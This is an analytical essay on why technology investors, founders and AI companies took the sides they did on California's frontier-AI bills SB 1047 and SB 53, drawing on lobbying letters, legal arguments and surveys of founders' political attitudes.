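In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told Wiener that SB 1047 would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken America's lead in AI. Its 2025 criticism began with the general question of who should regulate AI. On 6 February, its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued that state-by-state laws burden startups and that regulators should stay away from model development, according to Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). On 2 September, while SB 53 awaited its final votes, he and Jai Ramaswamy argued in an essay that many state AI bills, including proposals in California, went beyond what the Constitution allows.

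After the signing, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, was more positive. He said SB 53 included "some thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups", but that it was still wrong to regulate how companies develop the technology. He said in Tech Policy Press that doing so risked "squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players", much the same language the firm had used in 2024.

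SB 53 itself seems unlikely to squeeze out startups, because they have no duties under it unless they train a frontier model, and fairly light ones if they do. For example, their transparency reports need only include basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses.

McCune made a better argument to Reuters, saying the "biggest danger" of SB 53 was the precedent it set for states to lead in governing a national market, which would leave startups with "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes". The American Innovators Network's *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) used nearly the same phrase, though the group said it shared the bill's intent on transparency.

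On this account, the main problem with SB 53 is what other states might do next. The worry had some basis. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, a similar bill with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) counted more than 1,000 state bills on AI that year. Newsom himself promoted SB 53 as a precedent, and the signing announcement (Governor of California, 2025) called it "a model for the nation to follow". But most of the state bills had nothing to do with frontier models, so vetoing SB 53 would have done little to prevent a patchwork of state AI laws.

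### The Commerce Clause argument

Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would unconstitutionally apply to companies with no connection to California. In 2025 it expanded this argument into a general theory of which AI laws states may pass.

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that states may not excessively burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) concludes that Congress should govern the national AI market, that states should police harmful uses within their borders, and that states do not gain authority over the national market if Congress does nothing. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* draws the same line between harmful uses, such as fraud, and how companies build models. Midha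 had also drawn this line in 2024, but as a matter of good policy rather than constitutional law.

A company challenging SB 53 could try two arguments that appear in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*. The first is that a state may not control business conducted entirely elsewhere. The second relies on Pike balancing, a test under which a court strikes down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

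The biggest obstacle is National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs affected. An article in Lawfare argues that this case does not settle the matter for AI. A pork producer can at least keep its Californian pigs apart from the others, but an AI developer trains one model for the whole country and can't do a separate training run for California, so a state law that changes training changes the product for everyone.

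That is a fair distinction, but it does not help much against SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents. A developer can comply without changing its model. It must follow a safety framework, but it writes that framework itself. The argument would have been considerably stronger against SB 1047, which would have required safeguards and could have blocked a release. SB 53 also does not favor Californian developers, and the laws that courts most readily strike down under this doctrine are those that protect local firms.

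Congress had meanwhile had a chance to block state AI laws, as Andreessen Horowitz wanted. The original version of President Trump's 2025 budget law would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years, later cut to five, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove this moratorium. Farlow, in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, finds it ironic to use the dormant Commerce Clause against state AI laws after Congress had almost unanimously declined to stop them. Perault and Ramaswamy can reply that refusing to ban state laws is not the same as authorising them. They have a legal point, but the vote makes it awkward to claim that courts would be protecting Congress's wishes by striking down state AI laws.

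*The Evidence Gap*, a later paper by the firm's lawyers (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), acknowledges that judges "almost never have the data" to weigh a law's costs against its benefits well. Since the challenger must show that the burden is excessive, a lack of data would normally favour the state.

### The positions side by side

In this table, "silent" means the organisation is on neither of the committee's lists (dated 16 July and 11 September 2025) and made no known public statement.

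| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator | Opposed: founders' letter of June 2024, reported by Transformer | Silent: lists in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, July and September 2025 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed: a16z letter, 2 August 2024 | Critical but unregistered: McCune in Tech Policy Press, after the signing on 29 September 2025 |
| NVCA | Opposed: its letters of 6 August and 12 September 2024 | Silent: same committee lists, July and September 2025 |
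| Anthropic | Support if amended, 23 July 2024; cautiously favourable, 21 August 2024, both in its own letters | Support: Anthropic, 8 September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Opposed: its letter to Wiener, 21 August 2024 | Critical but unregistered: letter to Newsom in Industry Insider — California, 2025; welcomed the law after 29 September, in Tech Policy Press |
| Google | Opposed: June 2024 letter, quoted in Local News Matters | Silent: same committee lists, July and September 2025 |
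| Meta | Opposed: June 2024 letter, quoted in Local News Matters | Unregistered; "a positive step" after 29 September 2025, in Tech Policy Press |
| xAI | No known company position; Musk in favour, in his post of 26 August 2024 | Silent: same committee lists, July and September 2025 |
| Trade associations | Opposed: coalition letter joined by CCIA, 23 August 2024 | Chamber of Progress opposed; CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed unless amended: California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 11 September 2025 |
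| Individual founders | Over 130 opposed in the June 2024 letter, by the count in Local News Matters; Last, Musk and Buterin in favour, August and September 2024 | Newman, Stuhlmüller and Emrani in favour: Senator Scott Wiener's office, September 2025 |

### Why was the fight milder?

The simplest explanation is that SB 53 requires less than SB 1047 did. Liability was at the centre of the dispute over SB 1047, and *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, confirms that SB 53 adds none. This largely removes the reason for a developer to stop publishing the open-weight models that companies like Startups A and B build on, so it matters to startups as well as to the labs. The trade associations' warmer letters and Meta's change of tone both fit this explanation.

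The lack of audits explains less of the change in positions. The committee added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July, and Wiener had removed it by 5 September. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors were missing from the list both before the requirement was added and after it was removed. Anthropic's statement endorsing the bill doesn't mention audits, although it came three days after the final amendments, which might suggest that they mattered.

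McCune's remark about startups is direct evidence for a second explanation, that the revenue threshold made SB 53 more acceptable to investors, but the timing doesn't fit very well. The text that the committee considered on 16 July had no revenue threshold, and Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and NVCA had not registered opposition to it. They had had only eight days to react to the expanded bill, but in 2024 Y Combinator had gathered its founders' letter in less than 48 hours. Early-stage startups also had little need for the threshold because, as *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the EA Forum, points out, they could not afford to train a model large enough for the bill to cover. SB 1047 had exempted them on similar grounds, and investors had still fought it. My guess is that the threshold did more to deprive opponents of a good slogan than to remove a real burden.

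Newsom's Working Group probably helped too. The signing announcement called SB 53 "responsive to the recommendations" in its report, and the group's leaders said the law moved California towards their principle of "trust but verify". Anthropic cited the group in its endorsement. Even the trade associations used the report to argue their case, complaining that the bill departed from it, which is a much narrower dispute than whether California should regulate frontier models at all. A veto also looked less likely once Newsom's own experts had recommended something similar, so there was less reason to campaign for one. But no company said it had stayed quiet for this reason, and CCIA and the Chamber of Progress asked for a veto anyway.

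The last explanation is that opponents had moved the fight to Washington, where federal pre-emption could defeat every state bill at once. Perault argued for federal rules five months before Wiener expanded SB 53, so the move was not just a response to that bill. But Congress had dropped the moratorium from the budget law that Trump signed on 4 July, four days before the expansion. Opponents who had been counting on Congress to make SB 53 irrelevant then had more reason to fight in Sacramento, but there is little sign that they did. Their later campaigns suggest that they may have expected a second attempt in Congress to succeed.

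These explanations are hard to separate. The weaker bill and the Working Group are nearly the same explanation, because the group's report gave Wiener a model for a law based on disclosure. Pre-emption is easier to distinguish, because if it were the reason, opponents would have disliked SB 53 as much as SB 1047 but spent their effort elsewhere. Andreessen Horowitz mostly fits that description, but Meta doesn't, because it praised the law. The silence of Y Combinator and NVCA fits all of the explanations equally well.

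## Do technology founders share a general disposition against regulation?

Technology founders as a group probably do have a lasting, general dislike of regulation that shapes their views on particular laws. The best evidence is a 2017 survey in which most founders were Democrats but only about a fifth wanted the government to regulate business tightly. However, nobody seems to have published a survey of founders' views on SB 1047 or SB 53, so it is impossible to check whether the founders who fought SB 1047 were the ones who disliked regulation most.

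### What would it mean to predict a side?

To test whether founders hostile to regulation in general were more likely than others to oppose SB 1047, a researcher would have to measure both attitudes in the same people, preferably the general one first. The public letters show only the signers' positions on the bill. It would be circular to infer from a founder's signature on Y Combinator's letter that the founder dislikes regulation, and then use that dislike to explain the signature.

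Letters are also poor evidence of how common a view is. Suppose an investor sends a letter against a bill to 4,000 founders and 120 of them sign. One opponent in ten signed if 30 per cent of the founders oppose the bill, or one in thirty if 90 per cent do. Both rates are believable for busy people, and the letter would look the same in either case.

The closest thing to an industry survey is a poll of California voters by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for oversight of AI. According to the institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, 64 per cent of voters who worked in technology supported the bill in July 2024 and 17 per cent opposed it. The institute polled 1,000 voters online, with a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points. The margin for tech workers alone must be larger, but the institute did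 not publish how many of them it polled.

Tech workers' answers also depended on the question. In AIPI's (2024) full results, 64 per cent wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047 if it passed, but only 46 per cent wanted their own legislators to vote for it. AIPI later wrote another poll with an economist who opposed the bill, and *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters still supported it. So biased wording probably doesn't explain the bill's popularity with the public. But most tech workers are employees, and founders could easily have different views.

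### The 2017 survey of founders

The largest study of founders' politics is *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, by David Broockman and Neil Malhotra, who taught political economy at Stanford, and Gregory Ferenstein, a technology journalist. They drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from the 2013 listings of Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. In the last week of February 2017 they tried to survey 4,245 of them and got 691 responses (16 per cent). They left out 88 people who were neither American citizens nor residents.

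Most of the remaining 603 were millionaires, and the typical respondent's company had raised well over $1 million from venture capitalists. The researchers asked 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public the same questions in the same week, so differences in the news could not explain differences between the groups. Only about 70 people in the public sample were millionaires, a small group to compare with the founders.

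The founders were clearly on the left by most measures. Democrats made up 61.3 per cent and Republicans 14.1 per cent, and 75.2 per cent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. Most favoured higher taxes on incomes above $1 million (83 per cent) and universal health care even if it raised taxes (82 per cent).

Their views on regulation were very different. Some 82 per cent thought it was too hard to fire workers, 74 per cent wanted labour unions to have less influence, and 70 per cent did not want the government to regulate Uber like a taxi company. On an index that combined such questions, the founders were more conservative than ordinary Republicans and close to Republican donors.

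Broockman and colleagues also asked everyone to choose between four combinations of policies. The table shows the percentage of each group that chose each combination.

| | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats in the public | Republicans in the public | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight regulation, taxes on the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9 | 62.6 | 2.8 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
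| No tight regulation, taxes on the wealthy for social programmes | 60.1 | 34.7 | 20.9 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 30.3 |
| Tight regulation, no such taxes | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| No tight regulation, no such taxes | 19.3 | 1.5 | 74.7 | 3.9 | 27.4 | 28.8 |

The two rows without tight regulation together account for 79 per cent of founders, 62 per cent of ordinary Republicans and 40 per cent of ordinary Democrats. Founders were the only one of these groups in which a majority wanted redistribution without tight regulation. Malhotra (2023) calls this mixture "liberal-tarianism" in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*. Only 23.5 per cent of founders agreed with the libertarian view that government should do nothing except provide defence and police.

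### Were the founders just protecting their industry?

Founders who oppose regulation may simply be protecting their own companies' profits. Broockman and colleagues tested this by asking founders about regulating other industries, where they had less to gain.

Half of each group was asked whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Of the founders, 93 per cent thought Uber's practice was fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' was. Among the public, only 43 per cent of Democrats and 51 per cent of Republicans thought Uber's practice was fair, and majorities in both parties thought the florists' was unfair.

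This is good evidence that the founders were not merely defending a fellow technology company. It doesn't rule out broader self-interest, because florists and founders both run businesses and benefit if the public accepts that sellers may set their own prices. Thinking that expensive roses are fair is also very different from thinking that the state should not require safety tests.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the wording of the statement that government regulation of business does more harm than good. The founders' agreement averaged 2.61 on a four-point scale, and it rose by 0.28 points when the statement named the technology industry instead of business in general. This increase may not reflect self-interest, because agreement also rose by 0.46 points among Democratic donors and by 0.19 among ordinary Democrats, and the founders' reaction was not statistically different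 from that of either group.

Naming banks and other financial firms reduced the founders' agreement by 0.50 points, compared with 0.20 for ordinary Democrats. The founders' answers about technology and finance were 0.78 points apart, twice the gap among ordinary Democrats. Founders may have thought their own industry deserved more freedom than other industries, but Democratic donors had the same gap, and most of them had no obvious reason to protect technology companies.

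In the same experiment, when the statement named no industry, ordinary Democrats averaged 2.58, almost the same as the founders, while Democratic donors averaged 1.67. The founders' distinctive hostility to regulation therefore appears in their answers about particular policies and in their choice between four combinations, but not in their responses to this broad statement. A software founder and a shop assistant probably think of different things when asked about "regulation of business".

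The researchers also asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in three technology industries (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three others (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). On a scale from 0 to 1, the founders were 0.083 points more opposed to regulating the non-technology industries than the Democratic groups were. The gap was only 0.012 points wider for the technology industries, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the founders had been protecting their own industry, the gap should have widened much more.

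The founders favoured regulation less than other Democrats did, but they still leaned towards more of it if "stay the same" scores 0.5 and lower scores mean more regulation. For the non-technology industries (finance, health insurance and oil), the Democratic groups averaged 0.20 and the founders averaged 0.083 higher, or about 0.28. For the technology industries, the founders averaged about 0.35.

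The statistical model also explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in answers. Knowing that someone was a founder therefore barely helped predict whether they wanted more regulation of drones, even though the average difference between the groups was real.

Broockman told Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’*, that he was sure self-interest explained at least some of the founders' views, but that their attitudes to markets and government control mattered too. This is a fair reading of the experiments, which show that founders trust markets even when technology companies have nothing to gain. The experiments cannot measure how much of the founders' opposition to any one law comes from this trust.

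### Do founders start with these views or learn them?

In March 2018 the researchers surveyed Stanford undergraduates, most of whom had not yet had a chance to run a company. Among computer science students, 57 per cent wanted redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 60 per cent of founders and 39 per cent of biology students. The computer science students also resembled the founders in their views on Uber's and the florists' prices.

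This suggests that people who already trust markets are more likely to go into technology. The students supported taxes on the wealthy, which Broockman and colleagues point out they would have had a reason to oppose if they were planning to get rich. That is evidence against the explanation that they were thinking of their future careers. On labour unions, though, the computer science students had similar views to other Democrats, so founders may turn against unions only after they have had to manage employees.

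A later study, *The Politics of Small Business Owners* (Malhotra, Margalit and Shi, 2025), found stronger signs that experience matters. It surveyed 701 current and former owners of American businesses that had applied for government loans during the Covid-19 pandemic, and compared them with 1,586 people who had never owned a business. Owners with employees were 17.7 percentage points further towards the Republican end of a party scale than the comparison group, and 10.2 points further after adjusting for age, income, education and other differences. Owners without employees were no more Republican than the comparison group.

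Business owners who hire people have to deal with payroll rules, labour law and safety inspections. Owners with employees leaned Republican, but this lean disappeared when Malhotra and colleagues controlled for attitudes towards regulation. When explaining their party choice in their own words, 31.1 per cent of the Republicans among these owners cited regulation or the size of government, compared with 12.8 per cent of Republicans who had never owned a business.

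It is possible that conservative people are simply more likely to start businesses. The researchers found several results that count against this:

- People who had taken over a business were 17.6 points more Republican than people who had never owned one. Those who had started one were only 6.2 points more Republican, although they had made a more deliberate choice to become owners.
- Current owners were 11.7 points more Republican than the comparison group, and former owners only 2.2 points.
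- Owners were more willing to take risks and more individualistic, but neither trait predicted which party a person supported.

None of this is conclusive. People who inherit a family business may also inherit their parents' politics, and owners who closed their businesses may have been different from the start. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not track changes in anyone's views, and they describe their work as mainly descriptive. Their index of attitudes to regulation also mixes opinions about policy with experiences of following the rules, so business owners' different scores are unsurprising. Only 0.32 per cent of the owners they invited ended up in the sample. The researchers weighted it to match the full list of loan applicants, but weighting cannot correct for every difference between people who answer a pollster's text message and people who ignore it.

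The owners in this study ran restaurants, building firms and dental practices, not AI startups, but the founder of a startup with 20 employees also deals with payroll and labour law. If running a company makes people wary of regulation, some of the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter may have distrusted SB 1047 because of their experience with unrelated laws, even if they had not calculated what the bill would cost them.

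### How far does this carry over to the two bills?

The founder survey took place in 2017, seven years before the fight over SB 1047, and neither it nor the study of small businesses covered catastrophic risk from AI. The founder survey's closest questions were about drones and self-driving cars, which can kill people but not on the scale that SB 1047 addressed. A founder who thinks taxi regulation protects incumbents may still want strict rules for a laboratory that handles smallpox.

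The founders' views were most unusual on employment. They differed from Democratic donors by about 50 percentage points on whether it should be easier or harder to fire workers, but by 17 to 19 points on regulating products and on whether regulation does more harm than good. SB 1047 mostly concerned product safety, so the founders' overall score on regulation probably overstates how hostile they would be to the bill.

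The sample is also a poor match for the people who fought the bill. The researchers took names from Crunchbase's 2013 listings, so founders who started their first company during the AI boom could not have taken part. The researchers also did not set out to survey venture capitalists. Andreessen Horowitz or the members of NVCA could hold views similar to the founders', since many investors used to be founders, but the survey does not establish that.

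If founders had nevertheless divided over SB 1047 exactly as they divided over tight regulation in 2017, there would have been roughly four opponents for every supporter. The ratio is over 40 to one when The Markup's count of the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter is compared with the three startups in the sponsors' coalition. Even a strong predisposition against regulation would therefore explain why most founders opposed the bill, but not why the public record was so lopsided, which was probably due more to Y Combinator's reach.

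Founders' politics may also have changed since 2017. In his 2023 essay, Malhotra guessed that technology leaders had moved to the right on pandemic restrictions, racial equity and free speech, and noted growing hostility between the industry and the Biden administration. He admitted he had no survey evidence for the shift. If he was right, the shift was mostly on issues other than regulation, because founders' views on regulation were already close to those of Republican donors.

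### Later surveys of investors

Surveys from 2024 to 2026 add little evidence. VCs for Kamala (2024) surveyed venture capitalists who had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president. More than 800 had signed up, so many investors were still willing to back a Democrat. But they had selected themselves, like the signers of Y Combinator's letter, and supporting Harris did not commit them to any view on AI regulation.

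In the same week, Reuters interviewed Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud-computing company Box, for a report on what Harris's supporters in Silicon Valley wanted, *Exclusive-Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies* (2024). Levie said that rules should for now focus more on applications of AI than on the underlying models. His view was close to that of the bill's opponents at Andreessen Horowitz, and it fits the pattern of 2017, in which people could vote for Democrats and still want government to leave technology development alone.

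According to *Investor Insights* (Lehot, 2025), the share of investors worried about regulation in a survey by the data company PitchBook fell from 55 to 39 per cent in the first half of 2025. This is weak evidence of a real change in opinion, or of any effect from Newsom's veto. PitchBook surveyed only 32 investors, so 39 per cent is about a dozen people, and a few different respondents could have produced the whole change.

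In a survey of 56 venture capitalists between September 2025 and February 2026, 73 per cent thought that companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially (Fehlinger 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). Fehlinger was writing for one of the organisations that ran the project. That organisation promotes responsible AI as an investment, and the respondents may well have been unusually sympathetic to the idea. An investor who thinks that careful companies make more money can also conclude that the state does not need to force them to be careful.

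### Optimism as a creed

In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Ferenstein argued that founders were united by "a radical optimism in the future", which he thought was a deeper source of their views than trust in markets. He drew on interviews with dozens of founders and the 2017 survey, in which 80 per cent preferred economic growth to policies that would ensure equality but hold growth back. On this view, founders support public spending on education and research because it speeds up progress, and oppose regulation when they think it slows progress.

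Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, expressed a similar optimism in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023). He argued that technology and free markets are the main sources of human progress, and that slowing down AI would let people die because AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents. His list of the enemies of progress included talk of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe.

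The Manifesto fits the economic views of many founders in 2017. Andreessen wrote that profits do not conflict with a welfare system that protects vulnerable people, since markets create the wealth that pays for it. But he rejected a universal basic income, and the Manifesto as a whole is much more combative than the survey answers. A founder could think surge pricing was fair without agreeing that safety advocates were enemies of progress.

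Andreessen Horowitz applied the creed to politics in "The Little Tech Agenda", published in July 2024 while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. The summary in a16z's *Policy and regulation* calls bad government policies "the #1 threat to Little Tech". In a related statement on the same page, the firm promises to support candidates who favour an optimistic, technology-enabled future and to oppose those who would "choke off important technologies". The statement does not mention party, so in principle the firm could support a Democrat.

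*The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) draws the firm's usual distinction between harmful uses of AI and the development of models. That distinction leaves room for quite a lot of regulation, for example of fraud or discrimination that involves AI, but very little for SB 1047 or even SB 53.

For Andreessen Horowitz, these creeds are better evidence than a signature, because the Manifesto appeared almost four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Its readers could have predicted that the firm would fight the bill. But the Manifesto combines trust in markets, the belief that AI will save lives, and contempt for warnings about existential risk, so it is unclear from the text which of these mattered most. The firm also invests in AI companies, so it benefits from a creed that calls for fewer restrictions on them, even if its partners sincerely believe it.

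The Manifesto also does not represent everyone who opposed SB 1047. Many founders who signed Y Combinator's letter had probably read a short email about a bill that might send them to prison, and disliked it for that reason, whatever their views on progress.

### The founders who don't fit

Founders could share a general disposition against regulation even though some supported SB 1047. In 2017 about a fifth of founders wanted tight regulation of business, so one would expect some to support a law on AI safety. Nobody knows, however, whether Simon Last of Notion, Vitalik Buterin or the founders of Imbue held that view. They may have disliked regulation as much as their peers and made an exception for frontier models.

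At least two of the bill's supporters seem wary of regulation in general. Notion feared that a disaster would lead to overregulation, which would be an odd worry for a company that likes regulation. Elon Musk also backed the bill, although he has complained for years about the regulators of his cars and rockets, so his general attitude to regulation would have been a bad guide to his position.

A lasting disposition against regulation also has trouble explaining why founders' response changed. They organised a public letter against SB 1047 but no comparable one against SB 53, although they had little reason to like regulation more in September 2025 than in the summer of 2024. The disposition can explain this difference only in combination with the content of the bills, since someone who dislikes regulation may not bother to fight SB 53, the milder of the two.

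The frontier developers' positions are the hardest to explain by a shared disposition. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and both companies recruit from the same small group of researchers and engineers. Yet the companies disagreed about SB 1047, and an attitude common to both cannot explain why.

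## Did business interests predict who took which side?

Business interests predicted investors' positions on SB 1047 fairly well, but they were a much poorer predictor of the positions of the companies the bill would have regulated. Every venture capital firm known to have taken a side opposed the bill, as one would expect from firms that own shares in AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about the bill, even though they sold similar products and would have had the same duties under it. Most founders who fought the bill would have had no duties, so any business reason they had for opposing it was indirect.

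### Five kinds of business exposure

A company's business exposure to a bill is how the bill could change its costs, liability, competition or investment returns. If this exposure predicted positions, developers of covered models would have opposed SB 1047, because they would have had to pay for tests and audits and could have been fined. Startups that build on other companies' open-weight models would also have opposed it, because it might have led developers to stop publishing those models. A company competing with a covered developer would have supported the bill if it hurt that developer more. Companies that sell safety services would have supported it because it would have brought them customers.

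Investors in AI startups had a reason to oppose the bill even if it exempted nearly all the companies they had backed. Venture funds make most of their money from a few very successful companies, which are also the most likely to grow large enough for the bill to cover. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 100 AI startups. Most return little, but one becomes a model developer worth $50 billion, and the fund still owns 5 per cent of it, or $2.5 billion. A law that lowered this developer's value by 1 per cent would cost the fund $25 million, two and a half times what it invested in each startup.

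The table compares these predictions with the known positions on SB 1047.

| Exposure | Predicted side | Known positions | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing covered models | Oppose | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Microsoft neutral; Anthropic cautiously favourable; Elon Musk of xAI in favour; Imbue, a possible future developer, in favour | Mixed |
| Depending on others' open-weight models | Oppose | Engine and the AI Alliance opposed, partly on behalf of such startups; Y Combinator's signers probably included many | Good, but the number of signers who used open-weight models is unknown |
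| Holding shares in AI startups | Oppose | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and NVCA opposed, and reportedly the investor Ron Conway; no known venture firm in favour | Good |
| Competing with a covered developer | Support, if the rival suffers more | Musk and Imbue in favour, Anthropic cautiously so; OpenAI, Google and Meta compete with each other and opposed | Poor |
| Selling safety services | Support | Gray Swan took no position; its co-founder Dan Hendrycks in favour, but he gave up his stake | Hardly tested |

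The bill would have affected many of these companies in more than one way. xAI would have had to comply with it, but so would its competitors, so Musk had a business reason to take either side. This makes it easy to find a selfish motive for anyone after the fact. Better evidence comes from comparing companies that had the same business interests but disagreed, or from looking at what an organisation did when its interests changed.

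### Did the largest companies want the bill?

Opponents argued that SB 1047 would concentrate AI in the hands of "a few deep-pocketed tech behemoths", as Fortune summarised their view. If those firms had expected to benefit from this kind of regulatory capture, at least some of them should have supported the bill.

OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill, and Transformer reported that IBM opposed it outright. A Microsoft lobbyist said the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). Transformer also found that every major AI company was either lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was. Membership is weaker evidence of a company's position than lobbying, because companies can disagree with their trade groups. Anthropic belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill, but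 told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

In its letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz predicted that large companies with "armies of lawyers" would cope with SB 1047's certification rules while startups paid for expensive outside counsel. The bill could have had this effect even if no one intended it and the large companies didn't want the bill. But it applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model or more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered one. Large companies also employ people to work out whether a law would help them, so OpenAI, Google and Meta presumably decided that the liability would cost them more than any advantage over smaller rivals was worth.

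To support its point about lawyers, the firm claimed that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing power. It cited an article about why OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year. OpenAI could afford a compliance department, so it was a poor example of a company the rules would crush.

After the veto of SB 1047, shares in the chipmakers Nvidia and TSMC, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. If the bill had protected Alphabet and Microsoft from competition, the veto should have hurt their shares, but there is no sign of that in the average.

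The share prices are also evidence against the claim that the bill would have devastated the industry, but weaker evidence than the blog suggests. A prediction market had put the chance of a signature at 33 per cent the day before, so the veto should have raised prices by about a third of the damage investors expected. If they expected the bill to reduce a company's value by 3 per cent, its shares would have risen by only about 1 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from normal daily movements. The developers with the most at stake, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were not publicly traded.

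The best evidence that large companies tried to burden small ones comes from SB 53. Trade associations objected that the bill left out small developers, and their members would have benefited if smaller competitors had to follow the same rules. But the associations made this objection in a letter opposing the bill, which makes it less likely that they were trying to use regulation against competitors.

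### Why did founders outside the bill's scope oppose it?

The companies that signed Y Combinator's letter included healthcare and finance firms, according to ITPro. Few of them probably planned to spend $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one. NVCA counted more than 4,200 AI startups in California that had raised money since 2020, and SB 1047 would have directly regulated at most a handful of them.

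Startups' dependence on open-weight models is the most plausible business reason for their opposition to SB 1047. Before the veto, the AI Alliance warned that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make them rely more on proprietary ones. A startup with a $2 million budget for modifying a model had good reason to worry about that, but one that already paid for access to a closed model had much less to lose. The letter does not distinguish between the two groups.

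Startups that competed with OpenAI but spent too little to be covered by the bill also had a reason to support it, since its rules would have applied to their larger rival and not to them. Some of the startups that signed Y Combinator's letter opposing the bill were probably in this position, because many of them were developing AI.

A founder could have selfish reasons to oppose SB 1047 that would not show up in a calculation of what the bill would have cost the company. One who believed Y Combinator's false claim about prison had an obvious reason to sign. Founders also had an interest in staying on good terms with their investors.

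Like many of these startups, Notion built its software on other companies' models and expected no new duties, but it supported the bill. It bought models, so it had an interest in its suppliers being careful, and it could afford closed models if developers stopped publishing open ones.

This explanation of Notion's support is reasonable but incomplete, because many other software companies also buy AI models and would be hurt if a disaster destroyed customers' trust. If that interest were decisive, more of them should have supported SB 1047, but the sponsors named no other software company of this kind. Notion had little to lose by supporting the bill, given its business, but that does not explain why it wrote a letter.

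Imbue's support for SB 1047 is harder to explain by cost. In the letter quoted on the *Support for SB 1047* page, it endorsed rules that it might one day have to follow. Imbue had some competitive reason to support the bill, because OpenAI and Google would have faced the costs sooner. But a company that cared only about costs could have kept quiet and let the larger developers fight the bill.

### Anthropic and Musk

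Anthropic is the most useful case because it closely resembled OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three trained frontier models, sold access to closed ones and had published safety policies that would have made compliance easier. A law that bound every developer could also have stopped less careful companies from undercutting the rest. Anthropic made this argument for SB 53, which it thought would create "a level playing field", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. OpenAI and Google could have made the same argument in 2024, but they opposed SB 1047.

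Anthropic's investors do not explain why it differed from OpenAI over SB 1047 either. Anthropic had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon, Lovely reported, but it disagreed with Google about the bill. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had admitted in 2023 that "the incentives of corporations are horrendously warped, including ours". Commercial pressure may well explain why Anthropic asked for so many changes, but not why it, unlike OpenAI, thought the amended bill was worth having.

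Anthropic may also have gained more than its rivals from looking responsible. It presented itself to customers and recruits as the safety-focused AI company, so opposing a safety bill outright would have hurt its reputation more than OpenAI's. This is a business interest, but beliefs unrelated to business may explain why Anthropic chose that reputation in the first place.

Musk's rivalry with OpenAI gave him a possible reason to want the bill, since a law that slowed OpenAI down would have given xAI time to catch up. But SB 1047 would have applied to xAI too. As a newer company, xAI probably had more work left to do on safety procedures than OpenAI did, so the bill might have hurt xAI more than it helped.

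Musk called his support for SB 1047 "a tough call", which is only weak evidence that he wasn't simply attacking a competitor, since a shrewd competitor might say the same thing. His rivalry with OpenAI may have been an additional motive, but it would explain his support only if he thought the rules would hurt OpenAI more than xAI, and there is no good evidence that he did.

### The conflicts of interest each side alleged

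In its letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz disclosed that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI development firms and had over $35 billion in committed capital. It presented these investments as a source of "keen insight" into the technology, while its critics saw them as a reason for distrust. Both views can be right, because an investor with that many AI companies knows a lot about the industry and has a lot to lose.

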